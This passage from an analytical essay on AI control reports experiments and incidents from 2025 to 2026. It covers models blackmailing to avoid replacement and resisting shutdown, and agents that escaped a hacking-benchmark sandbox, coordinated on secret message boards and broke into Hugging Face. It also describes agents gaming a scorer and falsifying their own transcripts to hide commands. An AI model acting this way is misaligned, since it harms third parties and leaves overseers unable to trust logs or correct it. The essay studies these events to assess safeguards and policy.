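MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate the second problem by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. This would make a difference only because people and institutions would keep their usual speed, as if they were awake for just an hour and 40 minutes each day.

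For the same reason, a safety test that takes three months would become much less useful. At ten times the present pace, developers would make two and a half years of ordinary progress during the test. A company could wait for the result before training anything better, but it would give up most of the speed that made automation attractive.

AI could also speed up the work of keeping AI under control. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to move at similar speeds in purely digital areas such as computer security. AI might also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it could do everything, which would give people more time to adapt. Chan and colleagues are more worried about areas where defence depends on the physical world. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people must make the vaccine and give it to each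 patient.

Handing research over to AI also removes people who might notice a problem. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. A misaligned system doing this work could interfere with the training of its successors, and staff who no longer did the research themselves might lack the experience to recognise the interference. That would make Wiener's condition for keeping control harder to meet, because staff would take longer to notice and understand a problem while faster progress left them less time to correct it.

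## Experiments and real incidents, 2024 to 2026

Faster AI research threatens human control only if the systems it produces act against their operators' intentions. Until mid-2026, the best-known evidence that they might came from tests in which researchers invented a situation and watched what a model did. Then agents at OpenAI escaped a real test environment and broke into another company's systems.

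### Blackmail and shutdown tests

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, emails available to the model showed that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

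The scenario was contrived. The researchers had put the means of blackmail in front of the model and left it few harmless ways to avoid replacement, so the rates are a poor guide to behavior in ordinary use. It is harder to dismiss the finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. Bostrom had warned that tests would be weak evidence of safety because an AI might behave better when it believed it was being tested.

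Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment the same year. A model worked through a series of short maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Without instructions about the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 still interfered in seven.

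Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that o3 had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they made clear which order took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade then tested clearer instructions on more models and found that some still resisted, in up to 97% of runs. Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance, but probably not all of it.

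By 2026 Anthropic had largely fixed the blackmail. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and said its newer models no longer did it. Anthropic's follow-up to the original study described new kinds of failure, such as an agent altering records, hiding a code change or coaching a person to act on its behalf. A good score on a well-known test may not carry over to cases like these. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training a model directly on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

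### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from each other. The instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to find the limits of its models' abilities.

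This setup was quite close to the bounded services Drexler had recommended. Each agent had a narrow task and a limited budget, and it stopped when it submitted an answer or the budget ran out.

Some of the tasks had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be hacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

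*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, though normally with the hacking filters on. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

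### Six weeks of warnings

In May, agents at OpenAI began improvising ways to communicate while the company was still training the research model. The table uses the dates from the company's two August accounts.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | At about this time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet |
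| 26–27 June | Some gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff investigated an alert but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Their activity made the service crash | Security staff found the break-in and took the service offline |
| 7–8 July | They set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
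| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | They gained administrator control of an OpenAI computer cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and went public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July break-in did not realise how significant the agents' messages were. Yet an internal team had seen such messages in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had traced it to agents using a message board.

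People at OpenAI had therefore noticed most of the important facts before the attack, but nobody had put them together. In Wiener's terms, the company lost most of its time understanding the problem. The alert of 19 July came 54 days after the first sightings in May. The agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access in several of that company's computer clusters in less than 13 hours.

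### How 1,200 agents came to work together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July. On the evening of 8 July, one with an impossible task posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

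The 1,200 were a small minority of all the agents, at most about 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them joined in.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to work out the correct flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But some of them had read the published description of the benchmark and took it to mean that the automated scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they set out to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, hoping the company's files would reveal how the scorer worked.

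OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could simply have submitted their flags, and the whole campaign gained them nothing.

Much of the work outlasted the agents that began it. The agent that founded the board was running out of budget when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer a file of findings, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of other agents. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the newcomer.

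The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, including messages for telling others to wait or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The cooperation was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others complained that their requests to pause had no effect.

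Dwarkesh Patel called the agents a "civilization". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) points out that models work internally in mathematics but communicate in English, so their exchanges look eerily like people talking. That resemblance is a reason for caution about words like "loyalty" or "excitement", but the agents did coordinate by dividing up work and using each other's results.

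At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators do not know why. By that morning, the agents had run code on dozens of the company's servers, and they later copied four private code repositories. The attack was already dying down when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

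### Why the agents took part

The investigators had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. Nobody had time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think that most mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

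OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company also trains its models to work in teams when they have an official tool for it, and believes this generalised to unauthorised teamwork.

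The agents' transcripts included their chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Agents often wrote there that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was unauthorised, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators read the transcripts a few days after one of the earliest public accounts, Fortune (2026), appeared in late July. Fortune wrote that the AI did not know it was hacking, which does not fit the transcripts. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be fair, since some agents avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

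Messages from other agents could override such doubts. One agent paused on the grounds that it should not damage real infrastructure without authorisation. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone in charge had given permission. A single agent in a sealed sandbox would not have shown this weakness, because no other agent would have been there to give it the order.

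Some agents refused to take part after describing the attack as unethical. Others objected only to particular tactics. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the group was breaking into the company that hosted the dataset, and the first agent complied.

None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. One wrote that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Karnofsky had expected at least scattered warnings before a large group of AIs acted against people. Here the warnings came from a crashed service and security alerts.

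Many agents also gave up their own chances to help the others. Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them, so long-running agents recruited agents with little budget left to try them. One volunteer had a very large budget, but concluded that it would probably fail its own task and that sacrificing its run was therefore rational.

The usual example of instrumental convergence is a machine that resists being switched off, like Omohundro's chess robot. These agents sought access and resources, as instrumental convergence predicts, but often placed little value on their own survival. People who watch only for self-preservation could therefore miss a group of agents that will each stop running if that helps the others succeed.

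### Records the agents learned to falsify

The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so many tried to alter them. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. Every false entry they found was a small test. The agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

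The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving an automated scorer, and very rarely about deceiving people. In one of a few borderline cases, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. But false records meant to deceive the scorer could also have hidden the agents' actions from investigators.

The two investigations differ on what these attempts affected. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if OpenAI keeps logs other than those transcripts, but its statement is more reassuring than the investigators' evidence.

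### Three people and six days

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from these three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreement also ruled out investigating how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

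The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they depended on the company to select and provide the data. They estimate that the data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They write that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

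The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and sometimes described bad behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the agents lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed if the agents had.

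The basic facts are nevertheless fairly well established. OpenAI and the investigators agree on the main events, and Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently. The motives are less certain. It is also less certain that there were no serious attempts to deceive people, because a few cases among millions of words would be easy to miss.

### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another company's test environment was misconfigured. These cases are therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models can break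 out of a sandbox, but they show that a second developer's models would go beyond their assigned targets when they had the chance.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not have to escape from anything. As in the three cases Anthropic had disclosed, the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

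### How far the four-step argument got

Fairly strong arguments support treating the Hugging Face incident as a special case. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario", caused by an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, messages between agents and very persistent models. The company had also asked its agents to hack something, so they were much closer to attacking Hugging Face than an agent designing a drug would have been.

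Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, relays the observation that the company runs its users' untrusted models and code in more places than most services do. The agents were far from superintelligent. They were skilled at finding security flaws, but they spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

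OpenAI's best evidence that its ordinary safeguards would have helped comes from tests it ran after the incident. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that customers use, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new one.

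A hundredfold reduction in each agent's risk may also help less than it seems to when a company runs so many agents. If a company launches 20,000 agents and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a message board, it should expect about 20 boards. If safeguards reduce each agent's chance to 1 in 100,000, there is still an 18% chance of at least one board, and one was enough for hundreds of agents to share what they found.

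Some of the contributing conditions were not rare. Agents at OpenAI had been using improvised message boards since May, in training unrelated to hacking, and Wijk and colleagues note reports of similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Companies also want persistent agents that work well together, and real tasks sometimes turn out to be impossible.

Cotra thinks the incident was much more serious than she had expected. Before visiting OpenAI, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers. She later listed five things that surprised her:

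- how many separate agents had worked together
- how much they had communicated in secret
- that they mainly wanted to defeat the scorer and already had a way to get the answers
- how willing they were to sacrifice their own tasks for the group
- how much effort they put into falsifying their records

She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In late August she expected that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. It might then gain control of the company's AI development as staff handed over more of their work, while governments and armies came to depend on the same systems.

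I think the incident supports the early part of this path much better than the later part. All five surprises are about how effectively the agents pursued a better test score. The agents made long-term plans and cared about the group, but nobody has reported a plan to take power or to stay hidden after the test. Going from pursuing a score to making such plans would take a change in aims as well as ability. Cotra would reply that the agents were not trying to hide from people, and could probably have hidden much better if they had tried. That seems right, and it makes the lack of concealment from people less reassuring about future systems.

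The incident most clearly supports two of the four steps, misaligned aims and an opportunity to act. OpenAI was using the agents as tools, each with a narrow task, and they acted far outside those tasks. The harder a task was and the longer an agent worked on it, the more likely the agent was to join the others. A narrow goal therefore gave OpenAI little protection, and the limits on each agent mattered less once another could continue its work. The evidence on capability is mixed. The agents found previously unknown flaws and carried out a plan over several days, but they had no effective response when Hugging Face revoked their access.

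The fourth step did not happen, because people regained control. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and blocked the benchmark from running. This is evidence that people could recover control, though only from agents that were not trying to survive. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had found material left behind by the first group and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version and had to shut that down too.

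## The case for treating control as fragile, 2025 to 2026

Some people conclude from the Hugging Face incident that control is fragile, meaning that once AI systems are more capable, people could permanently lose control of them through a few ordinary mistakes. Others think the incident shows that people can recover from such mistakes and learn from them. The arguments for fragility are separate, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

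### Failures that allow no second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. Flying became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their planes and procedures. This works only while people can still make changes. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay about historical analogies, argues that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds the domain for its own ends and locks in a system the earlier occupants cannot undo.

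Suppose each new generation of AI has a 5% chance of a serious failure. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such failure is about 64%. People can use what they learn from a failure to make later generations safer if they can repair the damage, but an irreparable failure would leave them no chance to do so.

The logic is sound, but it requires the first serious failure to come from a system strong enough to overcome human control. Several weaker systems failed in 2026, and their operators improved their safeguards afterwards. Some of what they learned may not apply to a system that behaves well until it can overcome human control.

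*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether such a system would subjugate or kill people. It draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to explore other ways powerful agents come to coexist. Two armed neighbours, for example, may trade because a war would hurt them both. But such a balance protects people only while they can still help or hurt the AI, so it is less reassuring about a superintelligence than about the systems that come before it.

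### Safeguards that fail together

A company that expects a safeguard to fail sometimes can add others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three: monitoring to detect bad behaviour, alignment to make it less likely, and security measures to limit what a system can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail at once is:

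0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If whatever defeats one safeguard also defeats the other two, all three fail together 10% of the time, and the company gains nothing from having more than one.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. The table assumes that a shared flaw sometimes disables all of them at once and that they otherwise fail independently. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall.

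| Chance that the shared flaw strikes | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared flaw that occurs 1% of the time makes total failure about 11 times as likely. Adding a fourth safeguard then barely helps, and finding the flaw would help the company much more.

The model's written reasoning could be a shared weakness in OpenAI's three safeguards. The company's monitors read this reasoning to find out what a model is doing, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that it does not always reflect a model's real motives. If a misaligned model learned to write misleading reasons, alignment and monitoring would fail together. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make this less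 likely. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Models trained in much the same way as the systems they guard might have the same blind spots.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats failures as accidents, whereas an agent can keep looking for a way past the safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past all three, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed.

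On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training without internet access reached an external chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

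IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case, its structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it, and without monitoring the run would probably have lasted longer. Two safeguards, the network restrictions and the automatic shutdown, failed during the same run. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail in 1% of runs. A single incident can't show whether the failures had a common cause, the safeguards were less reliable than OpenAI believed, or both failed by bad luck.

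### What a 35-second stop achieves

Wiener warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine too late to stop it. OpenAI spent the second half of 2026 trying to respond faster, and twice paused some of its work to do so.

The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold but continued with smaller ones. Its reasons included the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for models the company does not plan to release.

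After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI did not resume training the escaped model and planned a new run instead.

The company has also built a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site ifeng explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Whenever a job requests more output from the model, the software checks the job's permission to run. Halting the job withdraws that permission, but copies can remain in temporary storage for up to 35 seconds. If the control system breaks down or somebody tampers with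 it, the software rejects all requests until the service is restored, so an attacker can't keep a job running simply by disabling the control system.

How long a misbehaving agent can run depends on the sum of three delays:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

| Situation | Detect and decide | Stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September, as it happened | 18 minutes | about 2.5 hours | about 2 hours 50 minutes |
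| The same alert, with a working 35-second halt | 18 minutes | 35 seconds | about 19 minutes |
| OpenAI's August targets, with the halt | up to 60 minutes | 35 seconds | about an hour |

A working halt would have shortened the September incident by almost 90%. The third row uses the targets OpenAI set in August, which allow 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before they have to pause the job. But the first 30 minutes begin only when the monitoring system flags something. If it flags nothing, there is no limit on how long the agent can run. A 35-second stop would have saved almost none of the weeks OpenAI took in July to recognise what its agents were doing.

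A fast stop could still help people decide sooner. If staff can halt a job in seconds and restart it later, they can pause it first and then investigate, instead of spending 30 minutes deciding whether the alert is real. With 10,000 jobs a day and a 1% rate of false alarms, this would mean 100 unnecessary pauses a day. That may be acceptable for research jobs, but it would be harder to accept in a hospital or a power grid.

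The halt also works only on models running on OpenAI's research computers, and the company has separate arrangements for its public services. An agent that has broken into another company's server can do nothing new there once OpenAI cuts off the model's output, but ordinary programs it left behind can keep running, and so can any stolen copy of the model.

### Supervising a more capable system

These measures rely on people understanding an alert well enough to act on it. Anthony Aguirre, who also proposed legal limits on AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence at all. He defines meaningful control by five abilities, which are easiest to see in the case of the drug company:

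- Comprehensibility: staff can understand why the system chose a molecule.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries: they can keep it out of patient records.
- Decision override: they can cancel its order to a laboratory.
- Emergency shutdown: they can turn it off.

Aguirre argues that control puts people in conflict with a system that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He expects people to lose, whatever restrictions they impose at the start. The gap in ability he has in mind is far larger than the one between prison guards and cleverer prisoners, whom the guards can hold because they have walls, keys and reinforcements. AI companies are also already asking their models to help build the safeguards.

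Aguirre also argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would leave people without real control. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a manager can check 100 of them at random. If she would reject 1% of the decisions, she has a 63% chance of finding at least one of those in a day's checks. If she would reject only 0.1%, the chance is about 10%. As the system improves, she finds fewer decisions to reject and becomes more likely to approve them without looking. The newsletter Import AI summarises Aguirre's thesis as AI absorbing people's power instead of granting them more.

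Some of the five abilities are easier to keep than others. People can switch off a machine they don't understand, so they could lose comprehensibility without losing the ability to stop the system. Aguirre's argument from conflict is much weaker for a system that accepts correction, because such a system would have no reason to fight its operators. He makes a strong case that people would understand and direct less and less of what a superintelligence does, but his case that they could not stop it depends more on the system being misaligned or on people having become too dependent on it to turn it off.

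Much weaker systems already show signs of trouble. AP's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six accounts of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models acting without authorisation or evading oversight.

### Amodei's warning about swarms

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears a catastrophe from systems well short of superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective".

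His warning about such swarms rests on a simple comparison:

1. The agents were seriously misaligned but did little damage.
2. AI capabilities are increasing quickly.
3. A more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could cause a catastrophe.

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would grow if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

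That window runs from about March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the warning. Amodei presented it as a worry and gave no probability. The comparison also holds misalignment constant while capabilities grow, but developers have changed their training and defenders are also getting better tools. Even a botnet covering the internet would not necessarily be a permanent loss of control. People could try to disconnect computers, wipe them and rebuild the networks, at enormous cost, but their success would depend on how well the swarm could survive the clean-up.

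In January, Amodei had been more critical of alarm, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the loudest voices in 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. His September essay explains why he now thinks slowing down makes sense. He argues that studying dangerous behaviour in the weak models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models provide much better evidence. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

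His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
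3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would make promises to slow down more credible, but they would not slow progress by themselves. Coordinated limits on progress come only in the second step, which requires Anthropic's rivals to agree and, for some measures, governments to remove legal obstacles.

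### Competition and the decision to stop

A company that knows it should stop may still fear what its rivals will do in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). When OpenAI announced its first pause the following year, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that "neither is stopping", though both companies were taking precautions.

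OpenAI nevertheless stopped important work twice without waiting for its rivals, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, that no company will ever slow down alone. But the shortest delay Amodei hopes for is more than 30 times as long as OpenAI's 11 days. A company that survives several short pauses might still lose its position during a long one.

Shared rules could reduce what each company loses by pausing for longer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan to limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI has not yet specified the limits or how to pass the checks.

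Agreements between rivals create legal problems, however. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing Amodei's call to slow down. Governments could provide legal protection, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

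### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades and under human control. Like Luuk, they object to equating intelligence with power, because people can decide how much access to give a system.

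Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control has many forms between approving every action by hand and trusting a system completely. A bank, for example, can limit the size of each payment an employee makes, require a second signature above a certain amount, audit the accounts and freeze them if something looks wrong, all without knowing everything the employee is thinking. Similar measures for AI include restricted permissions, independent monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a process automatically. Some of these measures would work even if the AI were misaligned.

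This is a good reply to the claim that people lose control as soon as they stop understanding a system. It is less convincing if the measures share a flaw. For example, the bank's second signature offers little protection if the same AI system prepares the payment, advises both signers and carries out the audit.

The second part of their case is that AI will be adopted slowly. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to reorganise buildings, machinery and work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and power companies will want evidence from less risky uses first. A badly misaligned system would therefore probably fail at something minor before anybody trusted it with something important. For instance, it might order far too many office supplies long before a government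 let it run a factory.

This argument fits the wider economy much better than AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that its developer starts using for research within a week. OpenAI was running the agents in the July incident in its own tests, so no hospital or power company had to adopt them first. Trusting systems gradually, starting with minor jobs, would also offer less protection against a treacherous turn, because the system would behave well in those jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and reduce, and researchers have already caught many failures, which gives that view some support.

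They also prefer resilience to prevention. Nobody can predict every way AI might cause harm, so they want societies to get better at absorbing damage and recovering from it, for example through incident reporting and stronger defences in many places. They worry that strict limits on who may build AI would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone.

Resilience works well against repeated, limited harms. If AI causes ten accidents a year that each cost $1 billion, halving the damage from each saves as much as preventing five of them. But if one of the ten permanently removes people's ability to respond, they cannot recover from it. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how likely such an accident is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it too speculative to build policy around, whereas Aguirre expects it if companies continue as they are now.

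### Defenders have AI too

AI can also help defend against attacks by AI, which warnings about such attacks can omit. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. OpenAI is also using its own models to run continual simulated attacks on its research environment, to find weaknesses before an escaped agent does.

Defenders have an advantage in software because they can search their complete code before releasing it, while an attacker often sees only the finished product. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defender removes 95% of the flaws, 50 remain, and the attacker has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the defender removes 99.5%, only five remain, and the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. Better AI could therefore greatly favour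 defenders if it helps them find nearly all the flaws.

Defenders also have to install the repairs, and finding a flaw quickly helps very little if a water company takes six months to update its computers. A company whose own system escapes may not have a stronger one to defend it, because the escaped system may be its best. The argument that AI can defend against AI is strongest when many organisations have models of similar strength and weakest when one system is far ahead.

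### The costs of too much caution

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, eWeek expects such computing demands to make it harder for new companies to build leading models and to make customers wait longer for new agents. That could leave fewer companies in control of AI, an outcome Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid.

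Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then lead to a million deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000.

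That threshold is low, so even a small risk could justify a long delay. But the delay has to reduce the risk, and stopping work does not guarantee that. A one-year delay could be well worthwhile if the most careful companies stop and use the time to learn how to align their systems. But if less careful companies use that year to catch up, people would lose the benefits and might also face a greater danger.

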